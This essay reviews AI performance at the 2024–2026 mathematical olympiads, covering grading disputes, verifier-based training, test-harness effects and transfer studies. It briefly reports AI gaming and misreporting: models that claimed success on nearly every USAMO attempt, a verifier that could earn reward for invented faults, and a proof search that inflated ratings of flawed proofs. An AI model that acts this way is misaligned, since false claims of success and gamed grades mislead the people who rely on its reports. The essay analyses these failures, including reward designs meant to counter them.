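It is less clear how much of this success required a trained model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry had solved with its language model. Choosing the points by rules of thumb raised the number to 28. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used an older algebraic technique and no machine learning, and solved only four fewer problems than the first AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry 2 solves all 30, so its language model probably helps with the hardest ones. But the engine accounts for most of the success and works only on plane geometry,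 which makes it a clear example of a method specialized for olympiads.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2025

Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, the core of OpenAI's 2025 team, discussed their work soon after the contest in a Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The ideas had started to take shape about six months earlier, and the final push took two months. DeepMind had already tried a prose system alongside AlphaProof in 2024, but OpenAI's team used only prose. Wei said they avoided Lean because informal reasoning covers much more of the world than anyone can formalise.

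The model worked on a problem for hours, whereas its predecessors had taken seconds or minutes. It also worked in parallel, using what Brown called a multi-agent component. The team had also found a way to apply reinforcement learning to "hard-to-verify tasks", such as proofs, which have no answer key. Wei said early progress on such tasks had excited the team.

OpenAI did not disclose enough for anyone to copy its method. Brown said that they probably couldn't go into much detail about the parallel part. OpenAI also did not explain how the training scored a proof, which problems the model practised on or how much computing the training used. To mark the IMO proofs, it hired former medallists. Three of them marked each proof, and they agreed on every mark, but people could not mark all the attempts in a training run that way.

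On Problem 6, the model used a lot of computation and then replied that it had no answer. Hsu found this a little disappointing but better than an invented solution. By contrast, models tested on the USAMO in early 2025 had claimed success on nearly every attempt. OpenAI has not explained the change.

Brown and Wei stressed that their techniques were general. They had worked together on an AI for the board game Diplomacy, and Brown had also worked on poker. He was proud of those projects, but they had taken years, and he no longer thought building a system that could do only one task was a good use of time. Hsu said that nothing in the IMO system was very specific to the IMO, and that the team hoped to use the same techniques to improve ChatGPT and OpenAI's agents.

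### DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one way to reward proofs written in prose, a problem OpenAI had left open. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to write proofs, a verifier to mark them and a meta-verifier to check the marking.

They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website with a large archive of contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and experts marked a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then give it a mark s′. If the expert's mark was s, the verifier's reward was

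R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier's reward is 1 for a mark of 0, 0.5 for a mark of 0.5, and 0 for a mark of 1.

Under this formula, a verifier can still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the correct low mark while listing faults that aren't there. So experts also rated the verifier's reports, and the team trained the meta-verifier on those ratings. Its rating, R_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward. Because the factors are multiplied, a correct mark with invented faults now gets little reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before, but the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from that same meta-verifier.

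The generator has to write a proof and then mark its own work. Its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), with R_Z = R_score × R_meta.

R_Y is the verifier's mark for the proof, and R_Z is the reward for the generator's self-assessment. R_score is based on a comparison of the generator's mark for its own proof with the verifier's mark, and R_meta is a rating of the generator's account of the proof's faults. If the layout is correct and that account gets a perfect rating, the rewards are as follows:

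| Verifier's mark for the proof | Generator's mark for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't solve a problem gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming success. The best strategy is to find and fix errors before answering. OpenAI may or may not have done something similar, but this is one way to train a model to admit when it can't solve a Problem 6.

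As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. So the team had the verifier examine each new proof many times, while the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest mark held up, the proof got that mark. If no fault held up, it got a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human marking.

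For the hardest contest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs using the criticisms from those checks, and stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six 2025 problems this way.

The reward formula is not specific to mathematics. In principle, a developer could use it for legal arguments or engineering plans, as long as experts can mark a first batch consistently and confirming a fault is easier than finding one. But DeepSeek took its problems from contests, and its experts were mathematicians marking proofs.

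### NVIDIA's Nemotron system

NVIDIA has released the models, training data, code and submitted proofs from its 2026 IMO entry. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes how the team trained two specialist versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model that NVIDIA had already released for general use.

The first specialist learned from examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote and revised proofs for about 15,800 hard problems from Art of Problem Solving, and the team also collected examples of marking. Filtering left 414,890 examples, nearly 70% of which were about marking proofs or checking the marks. The second specialist was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, so they were neither too easy nor too hard. The team largely copied DeepSeek's reward but cut the weight on honest self-assessment from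 0.24 to 0 and raised the other weight from 0.76 to 1. Rewarding self-assessment was apparently not essential for a gold medal, although the first specialist had seen many self-assessments in its examples.

At the contest, the ordinary model and the two specialists first wrote 384 proofs for each problem, with each model using eight different prompts 16 times. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or searching for a counterexample. The two specialists then each marked every proof eight times, without seeing a reference solution. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times.

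If it accepted none, it chose up to 16 of the best proofs and attached up to eight criticisms to each. All three models then wrote four revisions of each proof, producing up to 192 new proofs for the next round. The search ran for up to eight rounds. Finally, all three models marked the remaining candidates 16 times each on the IMO's 7-point scale, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

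The team tested its unanimity rule on 300 proofs from practice problems, using a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to determine which were correct. The rule rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs but accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect ones. A rule that required only 14 of the 16 judgments to be favorable accepted 17.0% of the incorrect proofs. Moshkov and colleagues chose the strict rule because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, whereas a rejected correct proof stays in the pool, where the system can still revise or submit it.

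Official IMO graders gave the system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold.

| Problem | Points | Tokens before the submitted proof was ready | Tokens in total | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.57 million | 218 million | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 227 million | 318 million | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 106 million | 641 million | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 20.4 million | 231 million | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 36.4 million | 253 million | 534 |
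| 6 | 1 | 312 million | 650 million | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | 707 million | 2.31 billion | 4,785 |

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour, so the total equals more than 500 chips running for all nine hours of the contest. More than half of it went to Problems 3 and 6, which together earned two points. On each day, the system settled on all its final proofs within the first 100 minutes and did not improve on them in the remaining hours.

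More attempts by the same model also helped surprisingly little. On 30 practice problems, 128 first-round attempts by the reinforcement-trained specialist produced accepted proofs for 13 problems, and doubling the attempts added only one. When the team added 128 attempts by the other specialist instead, the number rose to 18. (For this comparison one specialist did all the marking, under a looser rule.)

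### Why the verifiers overrated Problems 3 and 6

During the contest, the system's own marks added up to about 32 points, while the official total was 30. The whole difference came from failed attempts at Problems 3 and 6, which the verifiers gave about 2 points each on average and the graders gave 1. The search would have ended early if all 16 judgments had given full marks, but on both problems it ran until time was up, so the verifiers did not mistake these proofs for complete solutions.

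The marking scale does not seem to explain this, because the jury of outside models also gave a total of about 32 when the team had it mark the same proofs from 0 to 7 after the contest. The verifiers could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplied their average by 7, so a failed proof would get about 2 points if slightly more than half of the judgments called it generally correct.

Moshkov and colleagues conclude that language models seem to share a blind spot when they verify proofs. They don't identify the errors that the models missed on Problems 3 and 6, but they describe one from the practice set, where a proof relied on swapping columns freely, which the problem did not allow. All three Nemotron models gave this proof full marks eight times out of eight, although a counterexample showed that its answer was wrong. The outside jury gave it 0, so that blind spot was limited to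 the Nemotron models, which all derive from the same model. On Problems 3 and 6, however, the outside models also scored the proofs too high.

None of the models had a reference solution or the official marking scheme, and it is hard to guess from a failed proof alone which steps the graders will reward. The search probably made the problem worse. It generates hundreds of proofs and keeps those that the verifiers rate highest. These are mostly correct when the system can solve the problem, but otherwise they tend to be the wrong proofs whose errors the verifiers are worst at detecting. Further searching can then raise a proof's rating without improving the proof.

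More time improved the result on Problem 6 but not on Problem 3. NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline, and after 8 hours and 25 minutes it produced a new proof for Problem 6. A panel of mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme either, gave the proof 4 points.

### General methods or racing fruit flies

People had the same argument about computer chess. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that taught geneticists much about heredity. In 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, the computer scientist John McCarthy complained in *Science* that the field had wasted chess as a research tool. He compared it to geneticists spending decades breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced mostly very fast flies and only a little science.

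AlphaGeometry 2 fits that description well. AlphaProof fits it less well, because its learning algorithm comes from AlphaZero, a program that played chess. Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaZero's relatives have also found faster ways to sort data and multiply matrices. Chess did eventually lead to a general method, but only two decades after Deep Blue, and through people who were trying to do without chess-specific knowledge. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both played better than any human, and nobody could have told from their results alone which of them would be useful elsewhere. An IMO score likewise doesn't show whether a system will be useful outside the olympiad.

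NVIDIA's experiments are better evidence on this point than OpenAI's assurances, because the team ran its search with and without the specialists. On the 30 practice problems, worth 210 points, the ordinary model scored 162 when it did all the writing, marking and revising itself. The better of the two specialists scored 180, and the full system scored 188. If anything, the test was biased against the ordinary model, because the team had included ten problems it had failed to solve in a trial run. Special training made more difference to speed than to the final score. After one round, the ordinary model had 34 points from accepted proofs, while the specialist that learned from examples had 70.

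A similar cycle of writing, checking and revising is also used for code. Moshkov and colleagues cite work in which a model revises a program after seeing what happens when it runs. They also cite Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by putting publicly available models through such a cycle. NVIDIA tried several more elaborate versions, including one that combined ideas from different proofs, but none improved the final result.

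A sceptic can reply that DeepSeek and NVIDIA took their practice problems from the same archive of contests. The ordinary Nemotron model had probably trained on many contest problems too, so its 162 points don't show what a model without that practice could do. Brown's claim was about techniques, and a technique can be general even if the model it produces trained mostly on olympiads.

On this evidence, the methods became more general between 2024 and 2026, and the training data was most of what remained specific to olympiads. The verifier is the hardest part to move to another field, because it has to learn from experts who agree on what counts as correct. Contest mathematics has many such experts and a common standard of marking, yet the verifiers still made mistakes on the two hardest problems. A developer who wanted a verifier for business plans would need new experts, who would probably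 agree with each other much less. OpenAI's team said its progress on hard-to-verify tasks would carry over to other fields, but it has not explained how it judged the work during training, so outsiders can test the claim only by how well its models do in those fields.

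## What the olympiad results of 2024 to 2026 show

The best IMO score that any AI company announced rose from 28 points in 2024 (four of the six problems) to 35 in 2025 (five) and 42 in 2026 (all six). But the companies worked under different time limits, and different people marked their proofs.

| Year | System | Points | Time | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two to three days | Two mathematicians with IMO experience |
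| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental reasoning model | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former medallists working for OpenAI |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | The students' 4.5-hour limit | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | A fixed limit | The IMO, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | A fixed limit | The IMO, according to the company |

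### 2024: one point short of gold

Google DeepMind's systems solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the 2024 IMO. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, whose committee had drawn up that year's shortlist of problems, marked the proofs by the IMO's rules. The systems finished one point short of gold, but they took longer than the nine hours students are allowed.

AlphaProof's proof of Problem 6 attracted the most attention because almost no students solved that problem. It asks for a proof that any function with one property must also have another. A person would normally prove general facts about such functions, for instance that two different inputs never give the same output, and build on those. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case analysis. Greg Burnham noted in his Epoch AI preview of the 2025 contest that none of the seven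 solutions in the organisers' guide for graders looked like AlphaProof's. He suspected that most mathematicians would consider this kind of grinding a dead end for interesting problems.

AlphaProof failed on Problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics, where there seems to be no long routine work to do. Problem 5 was supposed to be of medium difficulty, but a year later Burnham gave it to OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times without getting a solution. The 28 points included a problem that nearly every student failed to solve, but not Problem 5, which about a third of them solved.

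### 2025: two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result first. Its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet, according to the announcement quoted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*. Former medallists, not the IMO, graded its work, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out.

Google announced its result the following Monday. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that their model had read the official problems and written its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. IMO coordinators had marked the proofs by the same criteria as students' scripts. In remarks recorded on Simon Willison's weblog, Google's Demis Hassabis said that the company had waited because the IMO Board had asked all AI labs to let independent experts verify the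 results and the students receive recognition first.

The choice of grader mattered because 35 was exactly the gold cutoff. Thang Luong of Google said that a company outside the official process "might have lost one point and gotten silver", according to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*. The warning was fair, but OpenAI had published its proofs, and Burnham examined both companies' solutions and found no logical gap in any of the five.

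People even disagreed about whether anyone's proofs had been officially graded. The day after Google's announcement, one of the contest's graders wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best". The grader considered asking a couple of coordinators to check a proof very different from sending it through channels that all the officials have endorsed. Google had a statement from the IMO's president confirming the 35 points, but it acknowledged in a footnote that the IMO had checked only the answers, not the system or how it had produced them.

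Both scores are therefore well supported, but the only evidence for the test conditions is the companies' own accounts. Those conditions also differed from a student's. Google gave its model a selection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach the IMO, while students can't take any notes into the exam.

### Burnham's case that the gold taught little

Before the contest, Burnham warned that a medal might reveal little. Afterwards, he argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the results had indeed revealed little, because of bad luck with the problems. He relied on the MOHS scale, on which Evan Chen rates the difficulty of olympiad problems in steps of 5, with 50 for the hardest.

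| Problem | MOHS rating | Area | How the two systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Solved in the way people solve it |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Solved in the way people solve it |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Solved in the way people solve it |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Not solved |

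The 2025 paper had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. Chen rated that problem 50, a rating only two others have received since 2000. The other five were rated 25 or below, and only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems rated that low. A system that could solve every problem rated up to 25 and none above would have scored 35, and so would one that could solve every problem up to 45, so scores on this paper do not distinguish between systems in that range.

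Earlier systems had also solved harder problems than any of the five. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USAMO. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, could solve Problem 3 of the 2025 paper, and it came fairly close on Problems 4 and 5.

Burnham also read the proofs and found little in them that he would call creative. In Problem 3, a function f turns positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers so that, for every a and b,

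f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a).

Both models started with the natural choice b = a. Then f(a) divides aᵃ − f(a)^f(a), and since f(a) divides f(a)^f(a), it must also divide aᵃ. They next tried prime numbers, which gave more facts of this kind, and these led to the solution.

Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but no public model on MathArena solved it. It concerns a triangle of points with n points along each side. Contestants must cover all the points with n lines and find how many of the lines can be "sunny", which means not parallel to any side. The three sides contain 3n − 3 points. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the sides in at most two points, so n such lines cover at most 2n of them. When n is 4 or more, that is too few, so one of the lines must run along a side. Removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 and the same number of sunny lines, and repeating this leaves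 only n = 3 to check. A person sees at once that the smaller triangle is the same problem. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to show it, and Burnham guesses that the extra thinking time made up for their poor spatial intuition.

Neither system found even the right answer to Problem 6. The task was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The obvious arrangement takes 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112.

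Burnham made one large concession: each system could submit only one proof per problem, and no computer could check proofs in ordinary prose, yet all five proofs were free of gaps. He thinks this kind of reliability matters far beyond mathematics, in any field where experts recognise good work but can't automate the checking. The public models that Balunovic and colleagues tested on the same paper scored below 40%, or less than 17 points. Burnham's argument is convincing about the hardest problem a model could solve, but the gold was new evidence of how often a model solved problems within its reach.

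### 2026: perfect scores

The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report, describes the conditions in Shanghai. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention and the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. It also claimed that no language model had ever had a perfect score under the official process. Huawei announced on 22 July that its system, Celia, had also scored 42.

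dots-note-3.0 is a model from Xiaohongshu, the social network company also known as RedNote. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that it was the lightest of three models in its family and that the company planned to release it openly.

In 2025 the IMO's president named Google in confirming its score. The reports on the Chinese scores quote only the companies, and the organisers seem to have issued no statement about them. The claims are plausible, since the IMO did grade AI entries in 2026, including NVIDIA's Nemotron system, which scored 30 points. The same reports mention no entry by Google or OpenAI, although Google had planned to return and try for a perfect score. This shows little, since either company may not have entered or may have withheld a result it didn't like.

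Deedy Das, the investor whose unofficial test gave four models 42 points each, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude. Model graders can be far too generous, so his test would be weak evidence on its own. A more careful study, discussed below, also gave 42 points to one of Anthropic's models and between 40 and 42 to one of OpenAI's.

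The 2026 exam was more informative than the 2025 one about weaker models. NVIDIA's system failed on Problems 3 and 6, and in the same careful study three models from just below the frontier never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs, though the strongest models did. Problem 3 was therefore hard enough to stop some good models but not all, a level of difficulty that Burnham had found missing a year earlier. The exam was less informative about the strongest systems, because several reached the maximum of 42, and that score doesn't show how much harder a problem they could have solved.

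*IMO 2025*, written by a grader, doubts that models can be properly compared across years, because the contest changes so much. The comparison between 2025 and 2026 still seems fairly sound. In 2025, public models scored under 17 points on an exam where students needed 35 for gold. In 2026 the gold cutoff was only 29, which suggests a harder exam, yet two public models scored 40 and 42 in their makers' ordinary coding software. Differences in software and grading between the tests would have to account for more than 20 points to explain the whole gain.

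### What six problems can tell

Luck also limits what a single score can show. A simple calculation, which none of these studies makes, gives an idea of how much. Suppose that a system has the same chance p of solving each problem, and that success on one problem doesn't affect the others. Its chance of solving at least five of six is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

A system with an 80% chance of solving each problem (p = 0.8) would score 35 or more in 66% of contests, and one with p = 0.6 would do so in 23%. If both sat the same paper, the weaker system would match or beat the stronger one 32% of the time.

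The stronger system is thus 2.8 times as likely to solve five or more problems. If someone thought the two systems were equally likely to be behind an anonymous entry, a score of at least five solved problems should raise their confidence that it came from the stronger one from 50% to 74%. A perfect score is better evidence, because a system with p = 0.8 is 5.6 times as likely to achieve it as one with p = 0.6.

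Both assumptions are false for a real olympiad paper. The problems are not equally hard, and a system that is weak in combinatorics will tend to fail all the combinatorics problems together. When difficulty varies this much, the score depends less on chance in the system's performance and more on which problems are set. A model that always solves problems up to a rating of 25 would have scored 35 in 2025, but it would score about 28 on a paper with the usual two hard problems. A score of 28 was enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025.

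Testers can measure a model's success rate on the same six problems quite precisely by running it on them many times. This reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't show how the model would do on six different problems.

### The same model with different software

Most of these scores were achieved by a model together with its harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) built AutoFyn, a harness for long tasks, and tested it on the 2026 olympiad problems. Their *AutoFyn Technical Report* has the clearest measurements of how much a harness matters.

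AutoFyn works in rounds and never changes the model itself. In each round, a coordinating agent sends other agents to explore approaches, plan a proof, write it and review it. If the proof fails review, it goes back for revision. At the end of the round, AutoFyn saves its findings in files and discards the conversation. The next round starts with only those files, so old material doesn't clutter the model's working memory.

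A round counts as progress only if an outside check supports it. For olympiad problems, this check can refute a proof but not confirm it. If the proof claims a bound, software searches small cases for a counterexample. If the proof contains a calculation, an algebra program looks for mistakes.

The study compared AutoFyn with the coding agents that the models' own makers provide. These are the totals out of 42:

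| Model | Maker's coding agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

The totals for the last three models are averages over three runs. Switching from the makers' agents to AutoFyn raises GLM 5.2 from bronze to gold by the 2026 cutoffs, and the two weaker Claude models from silver to gold. GLM 5.2 scores below Sonnet 5 in the makers' agents but above it in AutoFyn, so which model looks better at mathematics depends on the agent.

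AutoFyn did not help any of these three models with Problem 3. Without that problem, the most they could score was 35, and Opus 4.8 averaged less than a point below that. The harness seems to have made the models more reliable on problems within their reach, and Burnham conceded that the 2025 systems had made the same kind of gain.

The study can't show which part of AutoFyn helped because, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, the harnesses differed in running time, tools, access to retrieved material and the use of several agents. Retrieval is a particular concern. The problems came out after the models' training had ended, so the models could not remember the solutions, but a harness that can search the internet might find them. The researchers also made the product they were testing.

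The scores come from *Beyond the Model* (2026), a companion paper by Hasan, Dutta and Moon that also tested the makers' web interfaces and archives every marked solution. A frontier model other than the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The marking was stricter than the IMO's, with 7 points only for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. Under that rule, NVIDIA's system would lose the one point it got on each of its two failed problems, and its total would fall from 30 to 28, which would turn its gold into a silver.

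More computing has a similar effect to a better harness, and the two are hard to separate. On the 2025 paper, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament, and scores were still under 40%. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported gold-level results on the same problems for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other public models, using repeated checking and revision. One problem could take up to 100 runs of about 20 rounds each, which might mean thousands of calls to the model. Burnham noted in August 2025 that nobody had verified the result independently. If it is right, more computing and repeated revision could close much of the gap between a public model and a gold medal that summer.

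Other 2026 studies report even larger effects. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 got full marks on the IMO paper with a harness that makes it solve, review and verify over many sessions. The researchers also tested four models on 50 university-level contest problems that require proofs in Lean. Without a harness, none solved more than three.

The most surprising claim is in *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, solved all six problems of 2026. The model proposes a solution in prose, a second model translates the claim into Lean, a third checks that the translation matches the problem, and a fourth tries to prove the translated claim. When Lean rejects the proof, a judge decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was wrong, and sends the work back to the corresponding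 stage. The small model needed an average of 5.7 corrections to its mathematics per problem. Independent attempts without this feedback, 8 to 16 per problem, solved only one of the six.

Lean guarantees that each proof is valid for the translated statement, but only a language model checked that the translation matched the original problem. When Leang and colleagues switched off that check on the 2026 AIME, 45.5% of the certified answers were wrong. With the check on, none were, but AIME problems have known numerical answers to compare against, while most IMO problems ask for proofs. They also found a remaining gap between the small model's Lean proofs and its prose explanations, which are what human graders would have marked. A perfect score from so small a model is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.8's repeated failures on Problem 3. Either feedback from Lean is extremely helpful or at least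 one translated statement was easier than the real problem, and an independent reading of the six statements would settle which.

Low scores sometimes result from faults in the testing software. *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models on the 2026 IMO paper, run by Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. After the first round, Cline found bugs in how its own software called tools, which would have looked like bad mathematics in the results table if nobody had checked. It fixed them so that any lost points would reflect the models rather than the software.

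### Tao's objection about test conditions

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, objected in July 2025 to comparisons that ignore such differences. He asked readers to imagine students who had several days instead of four and a half hours, or a team leader who rewrote the problems in a more convenient form. The students might use calculators, textbooks and the internet. All six members of a team might work on the same problem together and submit only their best solution, and the leader might quietly withdraw the team if no solution was good enough. Tao's point was that students who would not win even a bronze medal under the normal rules might then win gold.

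He concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with one another or with students without a controlled test whose method the competitors did not choose. He added that he would not comment on any self-reported score unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

Most of the changes Tao imagined resemble the conditions under which actual systems worked. AlphaProof had days, and experts translated its problems. Google's 2025 model had hints and explored several solutions in parallel. NVIDIA's system submitted one proof out of hundreds. The reported 2026 rules address several of Tao's points by setting a deadline, banning human help and leaving the grading to the organisers. They apparently don't limit how many copies of a model may work on a problem or how much computing power the copies use.

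Withdrawal is the hardest of these to detect. Before the 2025 contest, Burnham pointed out that Google might publish an AlphaProof result only if it was impressive. If companies do this, the announced scores overstate how well AI systems do on average. The scores are still good evidence of what the best systems can do, because earlier failures don't make a correct proof wrong.

Tao's objection weakens the claim that an AI system earned a medal much more than it weakens the narrower claim that the system produced five correct proofs. A medal ranks a student against others who had the same hours and no help, and a system running hundreds of copies of itself did not work under those conditions.

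### The gold medal as a forecast

The IMO results also test forecasts, because several people had predicted when an AI would win gold. In February 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. They had been arguing about whether AI progress would be fairly smooth, as Christiano expected, or come in sudden jumps. They estimated the chance that an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest could win gold under the students' time limits. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

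Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men thought an AI gold unlikely. If Christiano's forecast is taken as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, the gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so someone who began equally confident in both should now favour him by two to one. Had no AI won gold, the same person should have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one, so neither result could have settled an argument about the shape of AI progress.

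The date also depended on details that have little to do with AI. In 2024 Google DeepMind missed gold by one point, although it also used more computing time than the terms allowed. In 2025 the paper had five problems of easy or medium difficulty. With the usual two hard problems, the same models might have solved only four.

Burnham's forecast, made days before the 2025 contest, also missed. He gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6 or show real creativity. Two language models each solved five problems, including Problem 3. In his preview, Burnham had written that solving either Problem 3 or Problem 6 would be at least a leap forward in writing proofs, but afterwards he called Problem 3 straightforward.

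Chen's rating supports the later judgement, even though it looks like changing the standard after the result. Burnham had used a problem's position on the paper to estimate its difficulty, and in 2025 that estimate was wrong. If he had given 5% to a problem rated 40 or more, the forecast would look sensible. He would still have underestimated how reliably the models could write proofs.

He had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of a gold medal. That forecast was never tested, because Google announced its result with Deep Think instead. But the company Harmonic, whose system also writes formal proofs, solved the five easier problems, much as he had expected AlphaProof to do.

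The 2025 forecast missed for a more general reason, which is that public models show what the companies could do some time earlier. Burnham took his baseline from the models he could examine, which could solve two of the six USAMO problems, and from Google's announcement about an unreleased model. OpenAI's system was only months old, and no outsider had seen it. In 2025, a few months were enough for the number of problems solved to rise from two to five.

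## Whether skill at mathematics carries over to other tasks

Olympiad scores matter to people outside mathematics only if something carries over from the contest to other work. Researchers call this transfer, but they use the word for three different claims, and each needs different evidence.

- *A model that trains on mathematics gets better at other things.* To test this, one trains a model on mathematics alone and compares it with its earlier self on coding, science or conversation.
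- *A training method that developers worked out on mathematics also works in other fields.* Here the model may train on chemistry or law, and what matters is whether the method still produces gains.
- *Models that score higher in mathematics also score higher elsewhere.* Checking this only takes a table of many models' scores.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a company with enough money could train its models separately for mathematics, law and coding, by unrelated methods, and their scores in all three would still rise together.

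### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly downloadable reasoning models on twelve benchmarks. Four tested mathematics, and four tested other kinds of reasoning: writing code, planning, graduate-level science and exams for healthcare specialists. The last four needed little reasoning and included answering questions about a passage, following instructions and telling facts from fabrications.

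The team summarised the results in a transferability index. For each benchmark, it took the model's gain over the base model that its makers had started from, as a fraction of the base model's score:

gain = (new score − base score) / base score.

It then averaged the gains within each group of benchmarks and divided one average by the other:

index = 100 × (average gain outside mathematics) / (average gain in mathematics).

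If a model doubled its mathematics scores and improved its coding and science scores by 20%, its index for other reasoning would be 20. A negative index means the model improved in mathematics and got worse elsewhere.

The results depended mostly on how the models were trained. All nine models that the paper lists as trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, with indices from −3 to −166. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning got better at those tasks. Eight of the nine fine-tuned models improved at other kinds of reasoning, and the damage was mainly to conversation and instruction-following. Huan and colleagues' conclusion that most models good at mathematics fail to transfer their gains is therefore too strong for their own figures.

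These models also differed in size, data and origin, so the team ran a controlled experiment. It took Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy of the model learned to imitate solutions by a larger Qwen model, after the team had thrown out those with wrong answers. Another copy tried the problems itself and earned a reward whenever its final answer was right. Neither saw anything but mathematics during this training. Some of the scores, in per cent:

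| Benchmark | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
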